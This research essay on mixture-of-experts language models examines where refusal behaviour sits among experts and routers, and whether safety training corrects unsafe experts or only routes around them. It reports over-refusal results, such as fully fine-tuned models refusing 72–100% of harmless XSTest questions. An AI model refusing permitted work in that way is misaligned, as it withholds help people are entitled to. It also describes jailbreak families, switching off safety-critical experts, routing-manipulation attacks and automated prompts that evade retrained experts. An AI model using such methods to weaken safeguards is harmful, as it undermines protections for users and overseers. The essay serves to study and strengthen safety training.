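The same study has better evidence for leaving some parts untrained. Zong and colleagues split the feed-forward weights into seven blocks of four layers and copied them into the hybrid one block at a time, each time choosing the block that helped most. The hybrid refused 13 requests with one block, 64 with six and 61 with all seven, so a whole block could keep its original weights without reducing refusals. But in a second pair of models, leaving out the last block lowered refusals from 21 to 12 out of 30 on one benchmark.

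The drop from 64 to 61 is small enough to be chance, but in smaller tests, five of six such sequences included a step where adding a safety-trained block lowered the number of refusals. The blocks interact, so the sum is only an approximation, and an untrained part can do either more or less damage than its term in the sum suggests.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tried to locate refusal inside GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. Intervening on a whole layer made the models answer most harmful requests. An intervention based on a single expert's output, at the same layer and token position, made them answer 54% as many on average. The average covers nine settings, since each model was tested with no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), a short one and a longer one. When the researchers could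 choose the best location for the single expert, the models answered 78% as many on average. They conclude that refusal is spread unevenly over the network and that part of the signal bypasses the experts.

The 54% is an average of very different results: 95 to 100% in OLMoE, 16 to 69% in GPT-OSS and 1 to 49% in Mixtral. The average also includes requests that the models answered without any intervention. With no system prompt, Mixtral answered 46% of the harmful requests before any intervention. Its score of 49% corresponds to answering about 45% under the single-expert intervention, so the intervention had no effect. Subtracting these baselines in all nine settings lowers the average from 54% to about 45%.

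The signal that bypasses the experts in one layer includes attention's output and everything that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, some of which came from earlier experts. Marbut and colleagues did not isolate attention, so their result does not show that a model could refuse without any help from its experts. They do report an indirect sign that attention matters. At the fixed location, the expert-based interventions reached 76% of the whole-layer effect without a system prompt but only 46% with a safety-related one. Attention carries information from the system prompt to later tokens, so it may supply more of the refusal when safety instructions are present.

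A model's refusals can depend heavily on a few frequently used experts. *SAFEX* (2025) counts an expert as safety-critical if the router uses it often for plain harmful requests but not for jailbreak versions of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 93.6% of harmful requests with all 6,144 of its experts and 71.6% with 12 safety-critical experts switched off. Refusal rates fell by 21 or 22 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE-16B with five experts switched off in each, and by about 20 points in Mixtral with two switched off.

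This concentration fits the view that safety training does not have to reach every expert. The 12 Qwen3 experts run often on plain harmful requests, so they probably also ran often on the safety data. Without them, the network still refused over 70% of requests.

The evidence suggests that routing counts alone cannot identify the experts that matter. Marbut and colleagues found that differences in routing between harmful and harmless requests did not reliably predict which experts carried the refusal signal, except to some extent in GPT-OSS. *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) reports that across five models, how often an expert runs is a poor guide to its influence on refusal, and raises the possibility of a rarely selected expert being pivotal. A developer therefore cannot dismiss an expert just because its routing probability is low.

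Routers also don't seem to send harmful requests to a separate set of refusal experts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* that routing changes far more with the topic of a request than with whether the model refuses or complies. A request for help with a chemical weapon would therefore use many of the same experts as an ordinary chemistry question.

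This finding can support either side. If the safety data contains little chemistry, the chemistry experts will get little safety training, and a harmful chemistry request will use them anyway. But if the model still refuses such requests, the refusal must come from parts of the network that are not specific to chemistry.

### Sparse and dense models compared

In an early comparison, *MoE-RBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), mixture-of-experts models gained more than dense ones from the same safety data. If missed experts were a serious problem, the mixture-of-experts models should have gained less, because every token of safety data trains all the feed-forward weights of a dense model. The paper fine-tuned both kinds of model on about 50,000 ordinary instructions, with and without 500 added safety examples, and matched the models roughly by the number of parameters active on each token.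 Without the safety examples, the two kinds gave about equally harmful answers. Adding the examples lowered the harmfulness scores more in the mixture-of-experts models.

These models were small, with at most about 3.5 billion active parameters, and the main comparisons used models with 16 or 32 experts per layer. One family was made by splitting the feed-forward layers of an existing dense model, so its experts may have been less specialised than those of a model like OLMoE. The result counts against the idea that sparse models in general respond poorly to safety data, but it is only weak evidence about a model with thousands of specialised experts.

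*SAFEX*, a more recent paper, compared larger models and found that sparse and dense models refused plain harmful requests at almost the same rate.

| Mixture-of-experts model | Refused | Dense model | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93.6% | Qwen3-32B | 92.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 87.4% | Qwen1.5-32B | 88.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.8% | Mistral-7B | 69.8% |

Jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate to 45.2% in the mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model and to 64.8% in the dense one. *SAFEX* attributes the larger fall to the sparse architecture, and it also found that jailbreaks change which experts run most. We would expect that change if jailbreaks led the router to experts with little safety training. However, the dense model also uses about ten times as many parameters on each token, which might itself make it harder to jailbreak.

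Jailbreaks lowered the dense model's refusal rate by 27.8 points, even though safety training had reached all of its feed-forward weights. Much of the 48.4-point fall in the mixture-of-experts model might therefore have happened even if every expert had processed plenty of safety data.

### Where the argument is weakest

*SAFEX* reports that refusal depends on a few experts, possibly because safety training never reached most of the others. If so, the model would be less likely to refuse a request that avoids the trained experts. But training that reached every expert could also leave refusal concentrated, if it mostly strengthened the experts that already distinguished harmful requests best. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how often each expert was active during safety training, and the routing counts in *SAFEX* come from test requests rather than training data.

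Whether one expert adds only a small term also depends on the model. In GPT-OSS, Marbut and colleagues found that the top expert has only about 1.1 times the weight of the lowest of the four selected experts. The model rescales these four weights to sum to 1, so each expert supplies about a quarter of the layer's expert output. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.04 would lower the refusal score by 1.25 instead of 0.2. The model would still refuse if the score started at 3, but if a jailbreak had already reduced it to 1, this one expert would turn the refusal into an answer.

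An expert that does not run does no harm, but a model can have hundreds of experts that rarely run. Suppose a tenth of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B each run on one token in a million. If they run independently, at least one of the 614 would run in about 24% of 450-token exchanges. In most of those exchanges, it would add one term on one token, which would rarely matter. The router may also have learned to keep harmful requests away from such experts. Researchers can check this by restoring the routing from before safety training.

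Small terms are more dangerous when they add up across layers. If a request used one low-exposure expert in each of OLMoE's 16 layers, and each expert lowered the score by 0.2, the total drop of 3.2 would turn a clear refusal into an answer. This could happen if one feature of the request, such as being in Russian, led the router to choose low-exposure experts in every layer. The example assumes that all of these experts make compliance more likely. None of these studies measured how strongly low-exposure experts affect refusal, or in which direction, and an expert that never processed safety data might have no consistent effect on it.

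## How much post-training changes the experts

The developers of some open models publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage of training. Researchers can compare these checkpoints to see how much post-training, which is all the training after pre-training, changes the experts. Most comparisons so far concern general instruction-following or mathematics rather than refusal, so they show how much experts usually change but not how safety data in particular affects them.

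### Which neurons and experts matter most

Zhou and colleagues followed OLMoE and Instella, another open mixture-of-experts model, through their released stages. At each checkpoint they ranked the neurons in each layer by importance. A neuron is a small unit inside an expert. It responds to each token with some strength, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the expert's output in proportion to that strength. The importance of neuron j in expert i is

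$$I_{i,j} = \sqrt{\sum_{x} \big(g_i(x)\, a_{i,j}(x)\big)^2} \;\; \lVert w_{i,j} \rVert$$

The sum runs over the tokens x of a fixed body of text. As before, g_i(x) is the router's weight for expert i. The factor a_{i,j}(x) is the neuron's activation, and the last factor is the length of the vector the neuron adds. An expert's importance is the sum of its neurons' scores.

To compare two checkpoints, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. They calculated it separately for each layer and each of 11 kinds of text. The table gives the medians.

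| Model | Stage of training | Neurons | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Base model → supervised fine-tuning | 0.9715 | 0.9886 |
| OLMoE | Supervised fine-tuning → DPO | 0.9980 | 0.9983 |
| OLMoE | DPO → final instruction-tuned model | 0.9994 | 0.9993 |
| Instella | Base model → supervised fine-tuning | 0.8531 | 0.9149 |
| Instella | Supervised fine-tuning → DPO | 0.9987 | 0.9994 |
| Instella | DPO → reasoning model | 0.9983 | 0.9993 |

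Nearly all of the reordering happened during supervised fine-tuning. In Instella, this stage changed the neuron ranking more than either of the two stages before it, with a mean correlation of 0.849 compared with 0.917 and 0.930. Pre-training as a whole changed the ranking far more in OLMoE, where the mean correlation for neurons between the first and last pre-training checkpoints was 0.337.

Some of the reordering came from routing. Zhou and colleagues ranked Instella's experts before and after supervised fine-tuning. The mean correlation between the two rankings was 0.788 when they ranked experts by the number of tokens processed, and 0.908 when they ranked them by importance. An expert can therefore move in the importance ranking without any change to its own weights, because the router sends it more or fewer tokens.

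### What a stable ranking can hide

The weights and the model's behaviour can change even when the correlation is near 1. For example, training could reverse the vector that a neuron adds to the output, so that a neuron that used to push the model towards compliance now pushes it towards refusal. The vector's length is the same, so the neuron's importance stays the same if nothing else changes.

A correlation over many neurons can also hide a large change in a few. Each layer of OLMoE has 65,536 expert neurons. If the 100 least important became the 100 most important, the correlation would still be about 0.991, which is higher than the median that Zhou and colleagues measured for supervised fine-tuning. The text they used to rank neurons covered subjects such as medicine, code and law but did not include a set of harmful requests, so changes that appear only on harmful requests would not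 affect the ranking.

The rankings are especially uninformative about rarely used experts. An expert that processes none of the test text at either checkpoint is at the bottom of both rankings, so it looks stable however much training changed its weights. The appendices separate the results by training stage and compare neurons with experts, but not frequently used experts with rarely used ones.

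### Updates that rounding erases

Comparing the weights themselves avoids these problems, but the result depends on their numerical precision. Developers usually run models in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If an update changes a weight of 0.02 by less than half that gap, about 0.00006, rounding undoes the change.

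Many fine-tuning updates are too small to change a weight stored in bf16. With a learning rate of 0.00002, Adam moves a weight with a steady gradient by about 0.00002 per step. If the training software stores weights only in bf16, it rounds away each of these updates, and a weight of 0.02 stays the same even after thousands of steps. Developers often avoid this by keeping a second copy of the weights, called master weights, in a 32-bit format. Small updates add up in the master weights, and the bf16 copy changes once the total is large enough.

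In *SONAR-MOE*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMoE on general instructions without master weights, at a peak learning rate of 0.00002. After 2,000 steps, 80.7% of the expert weights and about 77.5% of the other weights still had exactly their pre-trained values. Standard training nevertheless raised the model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 48.2% to 53.2%, while its scores on two other benchmarks barely moved.

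The experts changed almost as much as the rest of the network, even though the attention weights process every token and an average expert processes one in eight. We would expect this if Adam largely evens out the size of updates. But the two groups of weights may also differ in typical size, which affects how many updates are lost to rounding.

Fine-tuning changed an average of 19.3% of an expert's weights across all 1,024 experts. This average cannot show whether fine-tuning missed any experts. Fine-tuning could have changed about 19% of the weights in every expert, or 24% of the weights in four fifths of the experts and none in the rest.

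Rounding probably affects low-exposure experts most. Their gradients are noisier, so Adam tends to take smaller steps. At a learning rate of 0.00002, full-sized steps can change only weights smaller than about 0.008, and steps a quarter of that size can change only those smaller than about 0.002. Without master weights, rounding may therefore erase much of the little safety training these experts get.

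### How many stored weights reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning usually leaves far more of the stored weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or preference optimisation, and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. One of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is a large mixture-of-experts model that shares 86.0% of its weights with its base model. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged. The much higher figure from Mittal and colleagues is probably due to their short run and their lack of master weights.

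These percentages depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.001, neighbouring bf16 numbers are only about 0.000008 apart, so this rule can miss real changes in small weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a tolerance that scales with the weight, which amounts to checking whether the stored values are identical. They found that 36 to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The two lowest figures for reinforcement learning, about 36% and 38%, came from long training runs on a broad mix of subjects.

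The highest figure in their comparison, 91.7%, is for a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on mathematics, the only mixture-of-experts model they list. The model's size or training recipe could explain this figure just as well as many of its experts going untrained. Mukherjee and colleagues found an even higher figure, 95.2%, in a dense model with 70 billion parameters after DPO, compared with 81.4% in an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family.

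An unchanged weight may still have received gradients. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, so many of the updates had been small enough to be lost to rounding. They add that rounding explains only part of the sparsity, because the visible changes fall in similar places in different training runs.

In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with reinforcement learning. Each time the training system sent new weights to the copy of the model that generates answers, about 0.6% of the bf16 weights had changed, but more than 99% of the 32-bit master weights had. In one run, 2.4% of the weights would have changed in a finer 16-bit format, and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. Small changes can also become visible later in training. In *Sparsity Curse* (2026), which tracked two smaller models, the share of changed weights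 grew as reinforcement learning went on.

Hu and colleagues also checked whether reinforcement learning skips experts. They tracked expert tensors, the arrays that hold an expert's weights, over ten rounds of updates. They found that 97.98% of the tensors changed in every round and 14 (0.46%) never changed. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that post-training leaves most experts unchanged.

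The percentages of changed tensors are weaker evidence that the experts learned anything useful. A tensor counts as changed if even one of its more than a million weights changes, and momentum can move an expert's weights even if it processed no tokens in that round. The percentages also imply a total of about 3,072 tensors, while the model has 6,144 experts, so the count may not include all of them.

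### Comparing individual experts

*Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) compares every expert's weights before and after training, though for audio reasoning rather than refusal. The model, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, has 48 layers of 128 experts. The paper measures how far reinforcement learning moved each expert as

$$\frac{\lVert W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{before}} \rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the first third of the layers, all the experts changed by similar, moderate amounts. In the last quarter, many experts barely changed while a few changed moderately. The changes were small everywhere. In the first stage of training, they averaged about 0.11% in the lowest layer and 0.06% near the top.

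The experts that barely changed may have processed few tokens of the training data. *Audio-DeepThinker* suggests that training selectively changed the experts relevant to the task, but it does not compare how much each expert changed with how often it ran. Near the top of the network, the router's weights changed about three times as much as the experts' weights, and the paper concludes that the model mainly learned new routing. The size of the changes is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a small change to an expert could matter more than a larger change to the router.

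*Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) also scores individual experts, by how much fine-tuning changes the length of the vector the router uses to rate each one. This score does not measure whether the expert's own weights changed. If fine-tuning leaves the router frozen, every expert scores zero.

None of these studies plots the change in each expert's weights against its routing probability. If experts with little exposure keep their pre-training weights, the plot would show almost no change at low routing probabilities. If Adam largely makes up for low exposure, the line would be much flatter. Researchers would still need a control run without safety data to tell which changes came from safety training.

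### How small changes can have large effects

Mukherjee and colleagues showed that a small share of the weights can account for nearly the whole effect of training. They repeated two training runs from the same starting points, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did at least as well on reasoning tests as the models from the first runs, and over 90% of their weights matched. An expert whose weights mostly stay the same during safety training is therefore not necessarily unsafe.

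A small change has a large effect when its parts all work in the same direction. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a table of 2,000 by 2,000 weights, which are random numbers of typical size σ. The overall size of the table, measured as in *Audio-DeepThinker*, is 2,000σ. For an input x of length 1, the output along the refusal direction u is typically about σ. Now suppose training changes the table by 0.1% of its overall size, and the whole change turns input x into output along u:

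$$\Delta W = 0.001 \times 2000\,\sigma \; u x^{\top} = 2\sigma \; u x^{\top}$$

This change shifts the output for x by 2σ, or twice its typical size. A random change of the same overall size would shift it by only about 0.001σ. The change would not affect an input at right angles to x, so training could in principle change how the model handles one kind of request without changing how it handles others.

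Real updates are less concentrated than this. Mukherjee and colleagues found that they involve nearly every possible direction. Rounding to bf16 would also remove part of the shift. But a much smaller shift could still move a request across the refusal threshold if its score is already close.

Differences in many weights can also have almost no effect. Mittal and colleagues trained OLMoE for three steps with and without clipping the experts' gradients, and 47% of the expert weights differed between the two runs. In the full 2,000-step runs, clipping changed the loss on held-out text by only 0.0014. The number of changed weights, whether large or small, is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed.

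Small changes can also alter which experts run. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning only the attention layers of OLMoE and Mixtral shifted expert use more than fine-tuning only the feed-forward layers. Attention changes the vectors that the routers receive, and these changes can grow from layer to layer.

Routing decisions are often near-ties, which a tiny change in the router's scores can reverse. In *MoE Pretraining* (2026), 23.3% of the routing decisions in a model with 64 experts per layer were near-ties early in training, compared with 2.7% in a model with eight. The choice of experts can matter a great deal. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that one model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 49.7% when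 it kept the router's choices but ignored the router's weights, and by 1,667% when the experts were chosen at random.

Near-ties seem much less serious than random choices. In *MoE Pretraining*, tiny numerical differences between two training runs eventually changed nearly every routing decision in the 64-expert model. Yet the two runs' predictions differed no more than they did for the eight-expert model, where 68% of decisions changed. Many experts therefore seem interchangeable. However, two experts that are interchangeable on ordinary text could still affect refusal differently, especially if only one of them processed much safety data.

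## Whether safety training corrects experts or routes around them

Safety training can make a mixture-of-experts model refuse a request by changing the experts that process it, or by changing the router so that other experts process it. Suppose the router sends a request about poisons to expert 12, whose output pushes the model towards compliance. Training could change expert 12's weights so that its output no longer has this effect. It could also lower the router's score for expert 12 on this request, so that expert 30 runs instead. The model refuses either way, but if only the router changed, expert 12 still has its old weights, and a differently worded request might lead the router to select it again.

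Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RASA* that ordinary safety fine-tuning of mixture-of-experts models relies heavily on an alignment shortcut, in which training makes the model safer by changing its routing and leaves the unsafe experts uncorrected. They propose a training method, also called RASA, that is meant to prevent this.

### Finding the experts linked to failures

The method starts from pairs of requests with the same harmful aim. One is worded plainly, and the model refuses it. The other is a jailbreak version, and the model answers it. The researchers discard a pair if the model answers the plain version or refuses the jailbreak. For each expert i, they then calculate

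$$\Delta_i = \Pr(i \text{ runs} \mid \text{answered jailbreaks}) - \Pr(i \text{ runs} \mid \text{refused originals})$$

If the router selects an expert 20% of the time on the jailbreaks and 8% of the time on the originals, its Δ is 0.12. The experts with the highest Δ are the safety-critical experts in this study. They are nearly the opposite of the safety-critical experts in *SAFEX*, which run more on plain harmful requests than on jailbreaks.

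The researchers used three kinds of jailbreak, which alter the characters of a request, nest it in a story or reword it persuasively. In each batch of training data, they selected the 128 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts with the highest Δ. The sets for any two kinds of jailbreak shared about half their experts, compared with an eighth by chance. As a check, they also ranked the experts by integrated gradients, a slower method that estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an output. Between 94 and 102 of the top 128 experts in this ranking were also in the Δ set, and retraining these 128 instead gave almost the same harmlessness rate.

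Over all the batches for one kind of jailbreak, the method selected 234 to 265 different experts, and 86 to 96% of them were in the first four layers. Those layers contain 256 experts, so training must have updated at least 79% of them at some point. The method was therefore closer to retraining these layers than to repairing a few faulty experts.

This concentration comes from selecting experts one batch at a time. When Liang and colleagues averaged Δ over all batches, the top 128 experts were spread almost evenly over the 16 layers, with 4 to 12 in each. They conclude that Δ varies more from batch to batch in the lowest layers because different jailbreak prompts trigger different early experts. Some of the variation may be sampling noise, since the batch size was only 16.

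### Retraining the experts, then the router

RASA alternates between two steps. In the expert step, it freezes the router and trains only the selected experts to answer the jailbreaks with refusals. Another language model writes the refusals in varied wording, so that the experts do not just memorise one phrase.

In the router step, RASA freezes the experts and trains the router to treat the jailbreaks more like the refused originals. For each layer ℓ, it averages the router's weights over the originals to get one distribution over the experts, and does the same for the jailbreaks. The loss is the average difference between the two distributions:

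$$L_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{KL}\big(\bar p^{\,\text{refused}}_\ell \,\big\|\, \bar p^{\,\text{jailbreak}}_\ell\big)$$

L is the number of layers, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The full procedure runs for three rounds, and the researchers rebuild the set of pairs before each round.

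RASA also changes the routing, because its router step by design steers jailbreaks away from the safety-critical experts. Unlike the alleged shortcut, it first retrains those experts with the router frozen.

The table gives OLMoE's harmlessness rate on each kind of jailbreak. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

| Jailbreaks used in training | Altered characters | Nested story | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
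| None (original model) | 47% | 10% | 24% |
| Altered characters | 100% | 18% | 20% |
| Nested story | 38% | 100% | 16% |
| Persuasion | 39% | 58% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Training against one kind of jailbreak made the model refuse that kind completely, but it often did little against other kinds and sometimes made them more effective. This may be partly because some of the experts behind the other jailbreaks were not selected for training, though about half were. An expert can therefore go through safety training and still contribute to harmful answers on other kinds of text, so knowing which experts were trained is not enough to establish that they are safe.

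Training on all three kinds of jailbreak also protected the model against new harmful requests from another benchmark, with harmlessness rates of 87–99% when the requests used the same kinds. The rate was only 20% when a system of cooperating AI agents adapted its approach over several turns of conversation. A version of RASA designed for conversations raised it to 45–55%.

### Putting the original routing back

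If a fine-tuned model is safe because its router avoids unsafe experts, forcing it to use the original routing should make it unsafe again. Liang and colleagues tested this on OLMoE. They recorded which experts the original model selected in each layer while it read a jailbreak prompt. They then forced the fine-tuned model to use those experts while it read the same prompt, but let it use its own routing while it wrote its answer.

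They compared RASA with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, including those in attention and the router. The "gain kept" columns, calculated from their results, show how much of the improvement over the original model remained under the original routing.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning: own → original routing | Gain kept | RASA: own → original routing | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
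| Altered characters | 47% | 99% → 61% | 27% | 100% → 94% | 89% |
| Nested story | 10% | 100% → 54% | 49% | 100% → 96% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% → 55% | 41% | 100% → 96% | 95% |

In every test, more than half of the improvement from full fine-tuning depended on the new routing. On the altered-character jailbreaks, for example, full fine-tuning raised the rate by 52 points, and 14 of those points remained without the new routing. The fully fine-tuned version of Mixtral also lost about 40 points.

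The part that remained under the original routing shows that training also changed something other than routing. Liang and colleagues attribute this part to partial repair of the experts. But full fine-tuning also changed attention, and the test left those changes in place, so they could account for some or all of it. RASA updates only the experts and the router, so what remains under the original routing must come mostly from the retrained experts, and partly from the new router once the answer begins.

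Full fine-tuning also changed the routing more than RASA did. On the three kinds of jailbreak, the model's use of experts diverged from the original model's by 0.0327, 0.0538 and 0.0217 after full fine-tuning, and by 0.0063, 0.0061 and 0.0040 after RASA. The safety-critical experts ran 15 to 18% less often on jailbreaks after full fine-tuning, and 5 to 7% less often after RASA.

Those reductions are surprisingly small for a model that supposedly avoids its unsafe experts. After full fine-tuning, the safety-critical experts still ran at least 82% as often as before. Most jailbreaks must still have passed through many of them, and the model refused nearly all of those jailbreaks. The router could still be avoiding these experts on the few tokens that decide whether the model refuses, but an average over all tokens cannot show that.

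### Undoing and transplanting the repair

The researchers also swapped experts between the original OLMoE and the version trained with RASA. Restoring the original weights of the trained model's safety-critical experts lowered the harmlessness rate from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered it only to 92%. Copying the retrained experts into the original model raised the rate from 10% to 74%.

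The comparison with random experts is weaker than it looks because RASA updates only the experts it selects. Most experts in a random group still have their original weights, so restoring those weights changes nothing. If training updated about a quarter of all experts, as the counts by layer suggest, then about three quarters of the random group were untouched. The 92% figure therefore mostly shows that undoing a small part of the training has a small effect.

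The other two results are more useful because they separate the experts from the router. The combinations below assume a starting rate of 10%, which matches the nested-story jailbreaks.

| | Original router | Router trained with RASA |
|---|---|---|
| Original experts | 10% | 31% |
| Retrained experts | 74% | 100% |

The retrained experts alone account for 64 of the 90 points gained, and the trained router alone accounts for 21. In a version of RASA that skipped the router step and kept the original router throughout, training the experts raised the rates on the three kinds of jailbreak to 100%, 90% and 88%. Safety training can therefore work mainly by changing experts. *RASET* (Zhang and Li, 2026) likewise reports that a model's safety behaviour can change with little change in its routing.

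The transplant's 74% is well below the 96% that the RASA model scored in the restored-routing test, although both tests combine retrained experts with the original router's choices for the prompt. The restored-routing test let the new router choose the experts for the answer, and the transplant may have left out some of the retrained experts. If the first difference explains the gap, the restored-routing test understates how much the refusals depend on routing, perhaps for full fine-tuning as well as for RASA.

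### Whether the fall shows a shortcut

During full fine-tuning, the experts adapt to the new routing and attention weights. Forcing the old routing on them can give an expert vectors that it no longer normally processes, and combine its output with that of experts it doesn't normally run alongside. This could weaken refusal even if training had corrected every expert. Restoring the original routing also disturbs a fully fine-tuned model much more than a RASA model, because full fine-tuning moved the routing five to nine times as far. RASA's experts trained under a frozen router, which in the first round was the original one, so the test returns them to conditions close to those they were trained in.

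A good reply to this objection is that if the forced routing had simply broken the model, it would have produced nonsense, which a judge would probably not count as harmful. The harmlessness rate would then have stayed high. Instead, the model gave harmful answers to around 40% of the jailbreaks, so the disturbance must have damaged refusal much more than the ability to answer. That is plausible, because the refusals came from a short period of recent training, while the model had learned to answer under the original routing. But the test alone can't distinguish this kind of damage from a shortcut.

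As a control, researchers could force the fully fine-tuned model to use some other routing that differs from its own as much as the original model's routing does. If harmlessness fell just as far, the size of the routing change would explain the fall. If it stayed near 100%, the original routing must be unsafe in some specific way.

It would also help to run the original model with the fully fine-tuned model's routing. If the effects of the new routing and the new weights add up, the original weights under the new routing should score 85% on altered characters, 56% on nested stories and 69% on persuasion. Rates that high would be strong evidence for the shortcut, because the original experts would have become much safer without any correction. Rates close to the original 47%, 10% and 24% would mean the new routing helps only together with the new weights.

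Liang and colleagues do not report this test, but they ran two others that come close. In the first, they used an existing method that lowers the router's scores for experts associated with unsafe prompts while the model runs, without changing any weights. It raised OLMoE's harmlessness rate by only 3 points on each kind of jailbreak. In the second, they trained only the router, using RASA's router step. OLMoE then scored 18% on altered characters and 8% on nested stories, both lower than the original model's scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 4% to 6% on nested stories and stayed at 9% on persuasion.

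These results are evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut, in which the original model already has enough safe experts and training only has to send harmful requests to them. If that were true, at least one of these attempts would probably have worked. Full fine-tuning might still find a better routing, because it trains the router directly to produce refusals and neither of these methods does. More likely, it changes the routing and the weights together, and the refusals depend on both.

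Liang and colleagues also tested an automated attack that looks for prompts that avoid the retrained experts. It succeeded 85% of the time on the original OLMoE, 60% after full fine-tuning and 12% after RASA, which is a practical point in favour of RASA. But the attack also optimises its prompts for compliance in general, so we can't tell how many of the successes after full fine-tuning came from avoiding the retrained experts.

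### A fully fine-tuned model that refused almost everything

Full fine-tuning also made the models much less useful for ordinary requests. The original OLMoE refused 17% of the questions in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process. After full fine-tuning, it refused between 72% and 100%, depending on the jailbreaks used in training. With RASA, it refused between 12% and 24%. In the worst case, full fine-tuning reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 62% to about 1%.

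If the restored-routing test used these same models, its results are weaker evidence about normal safety training than they appear. A model that refuses nearly everything barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, as it would have to do for the shortcut to send harmful requests to safer experts. Training may have pushed the whole network towards refusal and changed the routing only as part of that. No developer would release such a model, and full fine-tuning with enough harmless examples might correct the experts more selectively.

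### Whether the selected experts had missed safety training

Even if full fine-tuning leaves some unsafe experts uncorrected, this does not show that OLMoE's earlier safety training missed them. Liang and colleagues selected safety-critical experts by their association with failures and did not measure how many safety-training tokens each one had processed, which could be thousands or none.

The association could also come from wording, because a jailbreak differs from the plain request in its wording as well as its result. A request with altered characters will use experts that handle unusual spelling, and a request nested in a story will use experts that handle fiction. These experts would have a high Δ whether or not they made the model comply. The concentration in the lowest layers fits this explanation, because those layers tend to respond to the surface form of text. Measuring the same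 experts on harmless requests with the same kind of wording would show how much of Δ comes from the wording alone.

This weakness affects the claim that the selected experts caused the problem, but not the finding that retraining them makes the model refuse. Another of the paper's results also makes the causal claim harder to defend. When the researchers trained the same number of randomly chosen experts instead, OLMoE refused the jailbreaks used in training just as reliably, although over-refusal was 22 to 72 points higher than with the selected experts.

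Liang and colleagues interpret this as further evidence for the shortcut. They think updating arbitrary experts disturbs the routing and makes the model appear safe without repairing the experts responsible. But the restored-routing test did not include these models, so it isn't clear that their refusals depended on routing. If refusal depends on the sum of many contributions, a simpler explanation is that almost any large enough group of experts can learn to push the total over the threshold. Randomly chosen experts also run on many harmless requests, which would explain the extra refusals. On this account, a developer can make a model refuse without correcting the particular experts that push towards compliance, although choosing carefully which experts to update reduces the side effects.

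The choice of judge probably matters less. Liang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge answers from the OLMoE model trained on all three kinds of jailbreak. The harmlessness rates it gave were 4 to 5 points lower than GPT-4o-mini's. A difference of that size could not explain a fall of 38 to 46 points, but the check did not cover answers given under forced routing, where the judges might disagree much more.

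The narrow range of models tested is a more serious limit. The detailed restored-routing results are for OLMoE, a small model. The researchers also found the shortcut in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, but they did not test models as large as DeepSeek-V3. None of the three tested models has shared experts.

### A model whose refusals survived altered routing

Sun and colleagues found that an attack that directly alters the router's choices got no harmful answers from DeepSeek-V2-Lite after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but succeeded in 22.73% of cases after GRPO. The supervised fine-tuning trained every weight, as full fine-tuning did in the OLMoE tests. If it had worked mainly by changing routing, we would expect the attack to undo at least some of the refusals.

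The training data may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues used 30,000 examples, half of them safety data and half ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The safety half is about 30 times as large as AdvBench, the set of roughly 500 harmful requests that Liang and colleagues used to build their jailbreaks. More safety data gives each expert more exposure, and the ordinary instructions penalise a model that refuses everything. If this explanation is right, full fine-tuning does correct experts when it has enough varied data, and the shortcut results mainly from training on a small, one-sided set.

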